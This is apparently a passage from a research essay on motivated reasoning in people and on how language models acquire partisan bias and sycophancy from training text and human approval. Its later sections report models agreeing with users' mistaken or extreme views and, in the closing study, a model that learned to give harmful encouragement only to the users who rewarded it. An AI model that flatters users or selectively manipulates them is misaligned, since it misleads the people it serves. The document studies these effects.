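Glüer-Pagin and Spectre raise a different objection. They accept Kahan and colleagues' explanation of the growth with numeracy for the sake of argument, but find no motivated reasoning in it. Kahan defines motivated reasoning as unconsciously giving evidence more or less weight depending on whether it suits one's identity. A highly numerate opponent of the ban sees at a glance that crime fell in 223 cities with a ban and rose in 75. According to Kahan and colleagues, this feels threatening, so the opponent works out the percentages and finds that the data count against the ban. The threat gave the opponent a motive to reason, but the reasoning was the same arithmetic that people do for the skin cream, and it gave the right answer.

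It is harder to explain why some numerate people go wrong by stopping at a welcome first impression. Kahan and colleagues say that nothing threatened these people, so they had no reason to go on. But nothing threatened numerate people in the skin-cream version either, and many of them did the arithmetic there. Nor can those who stopped have been hiding from an unwelcome result they had noticed, because they would have had to do the arithmetic to notice it. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre speculate that people avoid calculating about political subjects because they are afraid of what they might find. Even then, they argue, people have declined to reason but have not given any evidence the wrong weight.

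This conclusion depends on a narrow definition of motivated reasoning. For Kunda, a directional goal works partly by influencing which methods a person uses, and stopping is a method. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) describes the phenomenon even more broadly, as people being more likely to reach conclusions they want to reach. On either view, someone who stops working on a problem because they fear the answer is engaged in motivated reasoning.

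But Glüer-Pagin and Spectre's more general point holds even if the definition changes. The experiment records only the answers, and someone who stopped thinking out of fear would give the same answer as someone who stopped because their first impression was probably right. So even if the growth in bias with numeracy had replicated perfectly, it would not have shown that a motive was at work. In the small study that Kahan objected to, when participants had to consider competing interpretations of the data before answering, the more numerate were more likely than others to choose the correct one even if it contradicted their beliefs. This suggests that more numerate people can recognise a good argument when it is unwelcome, and that they go wrong by not looking for it.

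### Paying people to be right

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by changing the incentive. If they choose at random whom to pay for correct answers, the paid and unpaid groups should start with similar beliefs and favourite newspapers, so any systematic difference between their answers must come from the payment.

In four experiments, psychologists asked 3,364 Americans to judge the accuracy of 16 political headlines. Half of the headlines were true, and half suited Democrats while the rest suited Republicans. Some participants could earn up to a dollar for correct answers. In the first experiment, unpaid participants accepted 1.91 more headlines that suited their own side than the other side. Payment reduced this gap to 1.31, a 31% drop, and the reduction across all four experiments was about 30%. Most of the reduction came from paid participants accepting more true headlines that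 suited the other party. In the first experiment, unpaid participants accepted 38% of these and paid participants accepted 52%. Payment had no reliable effect on belief in false headlines.

The second experiment also paid some participants for predicting which headlines members of their own party would like on social media. The researchers scored everyone by the number of true headlines they accepted minus the number of false ones. People paid only for accuracy scored 3.01, while those paid for both accuracy and predictions scored 2.42. People paid only for predictions scored 1.78, compared with 2.02 for people paid nothing, though this difference could be chance. Thinking about what their party would like therefore seems to make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones. It also made them more willing to share headlines that suited their side, whether true or false.

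However, it had no detectable effect on partisan bias, meaning how much more readily people believed their own side's headlines. This is some evidence against the idea that social rewards cause the bias, although earning a dollar for guessing what other Democrats like differs greatly from the rewards of having Democratic friends.

In the fourth experiment, some participants received no money but read a short text saying that most people value accuracy and that sharing false content damages a person's reputation. The text also promised feedback on their answers. These participants accepted 44% of the true headlines that suited the other party, compared with 35% for people who got neither the text nor money and 49% for people who were paid. Because the text appealed to reputation, it was partly a social incentive itself. Wanting other people's good opinion can evidently make someone more accurate,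 if those people care about accuracy.

The study by Stein and colleagues looks at first like a contrary result. They suspected that earlier experiments had used claims that people could already know were true or false, so they wrote 20 short messages based on findings in academic journals that few people would have read. Half the messages reported the finding correctly and half reversed it. Across three experiments, 1,344 liberals and conservatives judged which messages were true. In the first experiment, participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. In the second, the amount was $1.50, more than in earlier studies of this kind. The table shows the percentage of messages that participants judged to be true.

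| Messages | Payment for accuracy | Suited own side | Suited other side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, first experiment | None | 68 | 40 | 28 |
| True, first experiment | 10 cents | 66 | 47 | 19 |
| False, first experiment | None | 52 | 26 | 26 |
| False, first experiment | 10 cents | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| True, second experiment | None | 63 | 33 | 30 |
| True, second experiment | $1.50 | 64 | 39 | 26 |
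| False, second experiment | None | 51 | 20 | 31 |
| False, second experiment | $1.50 | 45 | 23 | 22 |

Payment reduced the partisan difference by 33.5% in the first experiment and by 21.6% in the second, which leaves roughly 66% to 78% of it. The two sets of experiments therefore agree rather well, and the disagreement is mostly over whether to emphasize the roughly 30% that payment removes or the 70% that remains. They differ on false claims, where payment made Stein and colleagues' participants less willing to believe messages that suited their side, an effect the headline experiments didn't find.

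Paying participants fifteen times as much did not produce a larger reduction in bias. The two experiments recruited people from different websites, so the comparison is imperfect, but it does not support the idea that larger payments would eliminate the remaining bias.

### Answers that people don't believe

Some of the difference that payment removes may have been in what partisans said rather than in what they believed. Surveys normally don't penalize wrong answers, so partisans can use their answers to show support for their party, which researchers call cheerleading. For example, someone who says the economy is in ruins under the other party's president may know that unemployment is low, but dislike saying something nice about the president.

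If many answers are insincere, surveys exaggerate how far partisans disagree about facts. Payment should then reduce bias most on facts that people already know, because they can simply give the right answer. Stein and colleagues point out that the earlier experiments in which payment reduced bias mostly used published statistics and headlines that had already circulated. When a claim is unfamiliar, participants don't know the answer, so the offer of $1.50 only makes them try harder to guess.

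Payment can also change answers without making them more honest. In the headline experiments, paid participants spent slightly longer on each headline, so some may have reconsidered their opinion. Others may have kept their opinion but gave their guess of what the fact-checkers would say. The researchers doubt that this guessing explains much of the effect, because few participants admitted to it and the unpaid text about accuracy also worked, though less well. Stein and colleagues accept that some of their participants may have answered as they thought a social scientist would. If so, the partisan differences that remained under payment understate the real differences in belief.

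The 30% is a poor estimate of how much partisan bias comes from a motive to belong. Some of it is probably cheerleading, which involves a kind of group loyalty but no distorted reasoning, and some is ordinary carelessness that people correct when offered a dollar. A motive to belong could also explain some of the other 70%. If people don't notice that they are searching selectively, as Kunda argues, paying them to be accurate won't help them see where they went wrong.

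### What money leaves behind

Current evidence suggests that incentives for accuracy remove between a fifth and a third of the partisan difference in judgements of news and unfamiliar claims, and sometimes more when the facts are well known. In Stein and colleagues' second experiment, the remaining bias cost participants who were paid for accuracy an average of $7.20 each, or 57% of the bonus they could have earned. People rarely give up that much money just to show support for their party in an anonymous survey, so most of the remaining difference looks like sincere belief.

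Their third experiment tested whether people were just unsure and guessing in line with their politics. This time, calling a message false neither earned nor lost money, so anyone in doubt had a safe choice. In one condition, wrongly calling a message true cost $1.50 and rightly doing so earned only 50 cents. A risk-neutral person should then call a message true only if they think it at least 75% likely to be true. Payment in this condition reduced the partisan difference by 39% for true messages and 44% for false ones. More than half of the difference remained, so many participants were evidently confident in their answers.

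People can have this confidence without wanting to belong to a group. For example, suppose a man has heard from his friends, newspaper and church for twenty years that handgun bans fail. An experimenter offers him $1.50 to judge correctly a new claim that burglaries rose in a city after it passed a ban. The claim fits what he has learned, so he judges it true. A woman who has heard for twenty years that bans save lives judges it false. Both are trying to answer correctly, using what they learned from their groups. Stein and colleagues suggest that reliance on familiar sources and related beliefs may explain why payment had so little effect.

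However, differences in what partisans read can't fully explain their bias. Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) randomly assigned participants to Team Spain or Team Greece, and membership still changed which claims participants were willing to accept. Something about being on a side affects belief even when the sides don't differ systematically in background, though it need not be a wish to be accepted.

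Payment experiments also provide little evidence about how a sincere belief began. To keep her friends, the woman at the shooting club may have started saying that bans fail, and come to believe it after saying it often enough. If an experimenter offered her $1.50 for a correct answer ten years later, she would answer just as sincerely as the man who got the idea from his newspaper. Both would give the same answer and lose the same money, although only she needed a motive to form the belief.

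## How do group loyalties in training text carry over into a model?

A language model is more like the man who got his view of handgun bans from his newspaper than like the woman at the shooting club. In pretraining, developers penalize the model by −ln(p) for each word, where p is the probability it gave to the word that came next. As Savcisens points out, this penalty doesn't depend on whether the text is true. It also doesn't depend on whether anybody would like the model for writing it.

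Even so, a model can lower its penalty by learning how partisans argue. Suppose half the posts on a forum come from supporters of a handgun ban and half from opponents, and all of them discuss a new study that found a ban worked. Nine in ten supporters call the study "careful" and the rest call it "flawed", while opponents do the reverse. A model that ignores who is writing can do no better than give each word 50%, for an average penalty of 0.69. If the model can tell the writer's side from the opening lines, it can give 90% to the likelier word, and its average penalty falls to 0.33. Training therefore pushes the model to keep track of which side the writer is on and what that side says about inconvenient evidence.

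Some of the opponents may have dismissed the study to keep their friends. The model has no such motive, and it would learn the same habit from the same words if every opponent had sincerely found the study unconvincing.

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, gives a general version of this argument. A model predicting the next word can infer properties of the text's likely author, including beliefs and goals, and these inferences then influence what the model writes. On this account, a model could represent a writer's wish to please a group without having that wish itself, as a novelist can write convincing dialogue for a snob without being one.

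In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained separate models on tweets by committed Republicans and committed Democrats, then prompted each for opinions about the public figures and groups in a national election survey. The models' answers matched the survey results far better than those of several baseline methods.

### "We are" and "They are"

Most training text doesn't come sorted by party, so a model might pick up much less loyalty from the web as a whole. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* by giving 56 models sentences to complete that began with "We are" or "They are". They first released the work in 2023, and the models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, are now several generations old. The published study also covers chat models that needed a longer prompt, for a total of 77 models.

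For each model, the researchers collected 1,000 "We are" sentences and 1,000 "They are" sentences, and a separate program labelled them positive, neutral or negative. Across the 56 models, "We are" sentences were 93% more likely to be positive than "They are" sentences, which were 115% more likely to be negative. All but four models showed significant favouritism towards "we", and all but six showed significant hostility to "them".

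These percentages refer to odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Hu and colleagues fitted the equation

ln(odds of a positive sentence) = a + b₁·(begins "We are") + b₂·(variety of words) + b₃·(length),

in which the first variable is 1 for a "We are" sentence and 0 for a "They are" sentence. Changing "They" to "We" therefore multiplies the odds by e^b₁, which came to 1.93. If 30% of "They are" sentences were positive, for example, their odds would be 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.93 gives 0.83, which means that 45% of "We are" sentences would be positive. That is a large gap, though smaller than many readers would expect from "93% more likely".

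The researchers ran the same analysis on human-written sentences from four collections of web text commonly used for pretraining. They also trained twelve of the models further on tweets by American partisans, drawn from the collection that Jiang and colleagues had used. This further training was also next-word prediction, and nobody rated the results.

| Source of the sentences | "We are" more likely to be positive by | "They are" more likely to be negative by |
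|---|---|---|
| People, in web text | 68% | 70% |
| 56 models | 93% | 115% |
| Twelve models before the partisan tweets | 86% | 83% |
| The same models afterwards | 361% | 550% |

The pooled figures for the 56 models are higher than the human ones, but a few models with exceptionally hostile "They are" sentences may have raised them. Individually, 44 models were statistically indistinguishable from the human average in favouritism, and 42 in hostility. Most models seem to have reproduced roughly what was in their training text.

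Training on the partisan tweets had a much bigger effect. In the example above, an increase of 361% would mean that 66% of "We are" sentences were positive, compared with 30% of "They are" sentences. Before this training, the smallest GPT-2 model completed one sentence as "They are, however, capable of acting as an agent of change." A version trained on Republican tweets produced "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America", and one trained on Democratic tweets produced "They are just as despicable as Trump supporters."

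Partisan tweets differ from ordinary web text in many ways, so Hu and colleagues also varied the tweets, again using the smallest GPT-2 model. Removing half the positive sentences about "we", or half the negative sentences about "they", made only a slight difference. Removing all the sentences of one kind reduced the bias further. When they removed all the sentences of both kinds, the bias fell to about its level before training on the tweets, or lower, and the favouritism towards "we" almost disappeared. The training target was the same each time, so the difference must have come from the text. The experiment used a single small model, but it is good evidence that a model can acquire this pattern without any reward for loyalty.

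Preference training seems to reduce both favouritism and hostility, since models that had been through it tended to show less of each than the corresponding base models. This counts against the view that human approval is the main source. However, the researchers prompted the chat models differently, with a random sentence from the web as context. A few models could handle both prompts, and for some of these, changing the prompt alone changed the result.

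The pattern also appears in ordinary use. In two large collections of real conversations, the models' "We are" sentences were 80% more likely to be positive than their "They are" sentences, which were 57% more likely to be negative. The gaps were larger in the users' own sentences, at 86% and 158%, and the models may partly have been echoing them.

The finding also extends beyond English. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns*, tested ten Chinese models with prompts in Mandarin. The version published in 2026 reports consistent differences between in-group and out-group sentences. Training the models to follow instructions often narrowed the gap in sentiment, but the gap in toxicity was more persistent.

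### What the tone of a sentence can't show

None of these tests requires a model to judge evidence. A sentence can praise "us" or criticise "them" without being false or misreading any evidence. The tests also leave "we" undefined. One sentence that Hu and colleagues print, from a larger GPT-2 model, describes "a group of talented young people who are making it to the next level". This could come from a youth orchestra's home page, and many hotels, charities and law firms advertise themselves online with sentences that begin "We are". Some of the favouritism that models learn may therefore be self-promotion, which has little to do with loyalty to a group.

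The labels are also crude. In another of the printed sentences, the speakers apologise for an inconvenience. The program labelled it negative, which reduced the measured favouritism, although a company can apologise to customers without being disloyal to itself. Hu and colleagues describe their measure as a simplified view of complex phenomena and don't intend it for classifying single sentences.

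In a follow-up study, *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the pattern inside four models, the newest of which was Llama 3 8B. They wrote 660 prompts around identities such as professions, religions and political ideologies, and estimated how much each connection between a model's components contributed to the difference in tone. They then replaced the signals in the top 1% of connections with signals from an altered prompt. This reduced the bias score in Llama 3 8B by 36%, compared with 10% for an equal number of randomly chosen connections.

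The connections behind warmth towards "us" and those behind coldness towards "them" overlapped by 76% in the smallest model and 33% in Llama 3 8B. A single attachment to one's own side would more likely produce both through the same connections. The four models differ in too many ways to establish whether the overlap changes with size.

Disrupting these connections also made the models much worse at ordinary language tasks. Prama and colleagues conclude that the bias is entangled with general language processing. One would expect this if a model learns how people talk about "them" the same way it learns grammar. But the random replacements also did damage, so some of the harm may simply come from the crudeness of the method. The researchers say explicitly that they are measuring outputs, and they do not claim that models have social identities.

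### Left-leaning text and left-leaning answers

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, studied opinions on issues such as migration and taxes rather than the tone of sentences. They chose three families of models whose developers have published their training data, and used two other language models to label each document in large samples of that data as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection.

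| Collection and use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3, pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3, late pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb, pretraining of Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile, pretraining of Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
| Example answers for OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
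| Preference data for OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

The great majority of documents had no clear lean. The labelling models were more likely to miss left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

To measure the models' opinions, Ceron and colleagues used 239 policy statements from websites that help European voters choose a party. They reworded each statement and its instructions in 72 ways and sampled 30 answers to each version, which makes 2,160 answers per statement. They then grouped the statements into eight policy issues, such as welfare, migration, and law and order. For the documents, they calculated a stance on each issue as

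(S − O) / (S + O),

where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O the number that oppose it.

The last column of the table shows how closely the two sets of stances agree across the eight issues. A correlation of 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.88. The correlation was already above 0.9 in the OLMo 3 base model and rose only a little with post-training, which suggests that most of the match was in place before anyone trained the model on human preferences. Pythia is the exception, with many invalid answers and a correlation of 0.66 that isn't statistically significant.

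Eight issues is a small sample, and even Falcon 2's correlation has a margin of error from 0.46 to 0.98. The issues also aren't independent. People on the left tend to favour more welfare and environmental protection and to oppose restrictive migration policy, so a model and a collection of documents that both lean left will correlate strongly even if the model learned nothing about the particular issues. The correlation also ignores the strength of opinions, so a model could express every opinion twice as strongly as its training data does and still score a perfect 1.

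The four pretraining collections also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so Falcon 2's opinions would probably match Pythia's training data about as well as they match its own. The study therefore gives little reason to think that changing one collection would change the model trained on it, and Ceron and colleagues call the relation associative rather than causal.

All of this concerns political slant and not how the models judge evidence.

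### Changing what the model reads

Researchers can test how text affects a model by adding it to the model's training and comparing the results. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with articles that China's central government had scripted and instructed newspapers to publish. They trained Llama 2, which had seen little Chinese, on up to 64,000 of these articles. They trained other copies on state-controlled news that the government hadn't scripted, with similar subjects and dates, or on a random sample of Chinese web text. All the copies then received the same post-training in English.

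When asked in Chinese about China's politics, the copy of the model trained on 6,400 scripted news articles gave answers more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on the other two collections also made the answers more favourable, but by less. When the researchers asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on general web text both answered yes. The copy trained on scripted news answered no and described China as a democracy.

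The editors had a strong incentive to print those articles, but the model learned the government's position from them without any such incentive.

Commercial models show a similar pattern, although outsiders can't run the same experiment on them. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, and found no difference on questions about other subjects. Waight and colleagues also studied 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of a particular language. Models tended to describe a government more favourably in its own country's language if the press there was less free. The researchers got the same results with the newest models available when they published.

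A model that praises a government in one language and criticises it in another is closer to showing group-dependent bias than a model that leans the same way in every language. But a question in Chinese mostly draws on Chinese training text, so this can happen without the model identifying who is asking or being motivated by what they think. These experiments also measured only how favourable the answers were.

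In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) found an early link between partisan text and partisan judgement. They further pretrained copies of RoBERTa, a small model that fills in missing words, on left- or right-leaning news or Reddit posts. They then used each copy's reactions to 62 political statements to score it from −10 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Left-leaning Reddit posts moved the model's score on social questions from 2.97 to −3.03. Most of the other shifts were much smaller, and training on more partisan text for longer didn't push the model to either extreme.

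They then trained every copy to detect misinformation, using the same fact-checked examples. The copies that had read left-leaning text were stricter with misinformation from right-leaning outlets and more lenient with outlets such as CNN and *The New York Times*, and the right-leaning copies did the opposite. For example, both right-leaning copies accepted Donald Trump's 2016 claim that crime was reaching record levels, which fact-checkers had rated false, while both left-leaning copies rejected it. The verdicts were reversed for a false claim by Bernie Sanders about water bills in Flint. The original RoBERTa correctly rejected both claims.

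This looks a lot like the human results. It happened even though the last stage of training, on more than 20,000 examples, rewarded the copies only for giving the correct label, which is a little like paying people to be accurate. The copies' overall accuracy differed by less than three percentage points, so the partisan text affected which claims they got wrong more than how many.

However, the copies may have differed only in which claims they treated as likely to be true. A model trained on a lot of right-leaning news has processed many claims that crime is soaring, so it will treat another one as plausible. In a person, we might suspect a wish to belong as well, but nothing in these models' training gave them a reason to want either side to be right. If predicting partisan text is enough to produce the pattern in a model, then the same pattern in people is weaker evidence of a motive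 than it seems.

### A partisan direction inside one model

Each copy that Feng and colleagues trained had a single political lean. Today's assistants are trained on text from both parties, so one model could reproduce either side's way of arguing. Tam looked for signs of this in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an assistant small enough for outside researchers to examine in detail.

Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of Congress through the model, without training it on them, and recorded its internal activity. At each of the model's 32 layers, that activity is a list of 4,096 numbers. Tam fitted a probe, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, to give Republican tweets high scores and Democratic tweets low ones. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activity, and a tweet's score measures how far its activity lies along that direction.

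At layer 18, the probe's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.945, meaning that a randomly chosen Republican tweet scores higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On tweets left out when fitting the probe, the AUC was 0.935. The two parties' average scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d), which is roughly the difference between the average heights of men and women.

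When Tam asked the model which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right only 64.4% of the time. That figure isn't directly comparable with the AUC, and many of the tweets had no political content. Still, the model's activity evidently contains more information about party than its answers do.

A probe can find information that the model never uses. To test whether this direction affects what the model writes, Tam changed the activity at layer 18 during writing. If h is the list of numbers and w is the direction, scaled to length 1, then

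h′ = h − (h·w)w

removes whatever part of the activity lies along the direction. Adding a multiple of w pushes the activity towards the Republican side, and subtracting one pushes it towards the Democratic side.

Tam tried this on 150 prompts. Given the opening "Medicare for All would", the model predicted a more equitable system when pushed left and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when pushed right. It also invented sources to match, including a quotation it attributed to a real Republican congressman. Asked where in America to move, it recommended Portland and Seattle when pushed left and Tulsa and Omaha when pushed right. Pushing it either way hardly changed its advice on buying a car.

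In these examples, the direction has some influence on which side the model sounds like, but the effects are inconsistent. When pushed to the right on repealing Obamacare, the model warned of higher costs for sick people and listed medical charities that opposed repeal. Tam gives examples but not the share of prompts on which the model changed sides, so it is hard to know how reliable the method is.

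Removing the direction didn't reliably make the model neutral. The model wrote a bland biography of Bernie Sanders, but it also described Medicare for All as "a step back for patient care" and still gave a left-leaning answer on Obamacare. Tam suggests that one direction may not capture everything the model has learned about party, or that later layers may restore what the intervention removed. A general political lean could also come from the training text or from the raters whose preferences shaped the assistant, and it might not lie along this direction.

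Tam's experiment shows that the model represents the difference between the parties and that its writing partly depends on that representation. It doesn't test Tam's further claim that the model infers a user's politics and returns answers to match, because Tam changed the model's activity by hand and no user with known politics asked it anything. Any good predictor of political text would need a similar representation. A model that wanted the Republicans to win would need one too, but it would also need something that favoured one side when nobody was changing its activity.

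The experiment also can't show when the model acquired the direction, because Tam examined only the finished assistant. Tam proposes comparing base models with the assistants made from them to find out when in training the partisan adjustment appears.

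## Does training on human approval put a social incentive back?

A model can learn partisan habits from text without anyone rewarding it for loyalty to a group. Preference training then adds a social incentive, the approval of human raters. Whether this incentive also restores partisan bias depends on what the raters approve of.

Suppose raters tend to pick answers that side with the user. When a supporter of the handgun ban asks about a new study that found the ban had no effect, an assistant trained on those choices will find reasons to doubt the study. It will praise the same study when an opponent of the ban asks.

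### From raters' choices to a model's habits

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues showed that assistants of the time behaved much like this. The five they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, gave more positive feedback on an argument when users said they liked it, and more negative feedback when they said they disliked it.

To find out whether raters were responsible, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which crowdworkers, acting as the user, had picked the more helpful answer. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a statistical model used the labels to predict the crowdworkers' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. However, raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the chance that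 they preferred an answer by more than about 6%.

Even a small preference can have a large effect, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In the idealised version of training that they analyse, each possible answer gets a new probability,

new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z,

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user, and that the model starts out agreeing half the time. (The numbers are invented, and I assume for simplicity that all agreeing answers get the same score and all corrections get another.) The raters' odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and training multiplies the model's odds of agreeing by 1.5^β. If β is 1, the model ends up agreeing 60% of the time. If β is 5, it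 agrees 88% of the time, and if β is 10, it agrees 98% of the time.

More generally, training changes the probability of agreement by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the probability that the model agreed before training, m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) over agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average over corrections. If corrections score well enough to make m₀ the larger average, training reduces sycophancy. The effect is also tiny if p is close to zero. A model that is sure Canberra is the capital of Australia will almost never agree that it is Sydney, so training has little to amplify. It is less likely to be sure whether a study of handgun bans was careful, which makes political judgements of this kind more vulnerable.

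In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, reward models commonly favoured agreement, and the direction of a reward model's preference predicted whether training would make the model agree more or less. Their formula describes an ideal endpoint, however, and real training may not match it. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers were less likely to repeat a user's mistake. But this kind of sycophancy increased during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and the example answers probably contributed.

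### Do raters want agreement?

Raters might pick a sycophantic answer because it flatters them or because it persuades them. Sharma and colleagues tested the second possibility with 266 common misconceptions. They showed crowdworkers a convincing answer that endorsed a misconception and a helpful one that corrected it. The crowdworkers hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so agreement didn't flatter them, and they weren't allowed to look anything up. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot.

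Training on human approval gives an assistant an incentive to be persuasive, whether or not it is right. This incentive is closer to the one in the press-secretary account of human reasoning than to the wish to be liked, since a press secretary also has to convince strangers who can't easily check the facts.

More recent evidence suggests that raters have only a weak preference for agreement. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with valid claims from unwarranted agreement. They graded answers in three datasets of human preferences using a language model whose judgements matched people's in about 92% of test cases. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

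| Dataset and raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, crowdworkers in the role of user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, real users | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, raters in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the overall gap comes from a preference for agreeing with valid claims, which is not worrying in itself. But the largest figure in the table comes from real users, who preferred to be told they were right about moral or interpersonal matters when they were wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot who was to blame for a real quarrel with a brother has more at stake than a crowdworker pretending to ask.

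Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple story in which raters teach models to flatter. But they didn't train any models on these choices, and Shapira and colleagues' argument implies that training could amplify even a small gap. A model rewarded for agreeing with valid claims might also learn to associate reward with agreement in general.

Developers can introduce the same incentive without asking raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading criteria for 20 admirable values, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Another model graded answers by these criteria while a small Llama model trained on the grades. Versions trained to favour a value agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for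 versions trained to favour its opposite, and the gap grew throughout training. But the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause this problem. When they picked 20 values at random, favouring the value increased inappropriate agreement for some values and reduced it for others.

The same study found a larger effect from telling an already trained model about the user. Across 14 models, adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were evidently responding to the match between the profile and the question. The profiles and questions were synthetic, so the results measure how sensitive the models are but don't estimate how often they mislead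 real users.

### Who the user is and what the user thinks

A profile can affect an answer through the user's group or opinions. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had GPT-4.1 write 450 political dilemmas about the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, and a neutral news item for each with evidence for both sides. In one item, investment in new renewable energy projects rose by 22% and manufacturers' compliance costs rose by 12% after air-quality standards became stricter.

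Thirteen models commented on each item in up to 200 words after being told the user's political identity, the user's opinion, both, or neither. The identities were nine types of American voter defined by the Pew Research Center, from "Progressive Left" to "Faith and Flag Conservatives". The opinions, also written by GPT-4.1, were first-person arguments for the left or the right. They were written in the voice of the given type of voter when the models received both, and were otherwise meant to give no clue to the speaker's identity. A panel of three language models scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), and the researchers measured how far the score moved from the condition with no user information.

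All 13 models moved towards the politics they inferred from the identity alone. Kimi-K2.5 moved by up to 9 points to the right for conservative identities and 7 to the left for progressive ones. Most models also moved towards a stated opinion, but the models most affected by identity tended to be least affected by opinion. The rank correlation between the two effects was −0.76, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. With only 13 models, that figure is imprecise, but a strong positive relationship looks very unlikely.

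The contrast is clearest between Kimi-K2.5, which responded more to the user's identity, and Llama-3.3-70B, which responded more to the user's stated opinions. The gap between the effects of right-wing and left-wing identities was 15.8 points for Kimi and 4.6 for Llama. For stated opinions, the gap was −5.2 points for Kimi and 10.3 for Llama. The negative gap means that Kimi moved left when the user argued for the right, and right when the user argued for the left. When a user labelled a "Committed Conservative" gave a left-wing opinion, Kimi still moved 6.9 points to the right.

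Kimi's answers followed the stereotype rather than what the user had just said. This looks more like a learned association between groups and opinions than an effort to please, because someone who wanted the user's approval would pay attention to what the user said. The results as a whole also count against a single wish to please that is stronger in some models than in others, because such a wish should make a model sensitive to both kinds of information.

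The judges also recorded whether each comment treated only one side as defensible and whether it left out one side's facts or arguments.

| Information about the user | Treats one side as the only defensible one | Leaves out one side's case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 9% |
| Identity | 30% | 20% |
| Opinion | 38% | 28% |
| Both | 49% | 39% |

These figures come closer to showing motivated reasoning than a shift in political score does, because the models were selecting evidence from the same news item. Comments written for an identity were also less obviously one-sided than those written in response to an opinion, so a user might find the bias harder to notice.

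The identity condition doesn't fully separate agreeing with users from speaking for them. The models received the name of the user's group and a summary of its background and politics, with instructions to provide an opinion for this user without mentioning the group. A model could reasonably take that as a request to write what such a person would say. Fu and colleagues noticed that some models became more detached for Faith and Flag Conservatives, analysing the group instead of speaking as one of its members, which suggests that they were speaking as members of the other groups. Explicitly assigning personas to five of the models changed their starting positions but hardly changed how far a user could move them.

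The scores also depend on the three judges, two of which were among the 13 models tested and so graded their own comments. The judges ranked the models' starting positions almost identically, but they agreed much less about the shifts when a comment responded to both identity and opinion, with correlations as low as 0.38. On 100 of those comments, the correlation between the judges' average score and human ratings was 0.63. That is high enough to detect large average shifts, but too low to trust the score of an individual comment. Because Fu and colleagues tested only finished assistants, they can't tell whether preference training or pretraining produced the shifts.

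### Training on users' own ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). When users asked political questions, the model learned to infer their opinions and agree strongly, even with extreme ones. In another setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the model learned to give it to those users while treating everyone else properly.

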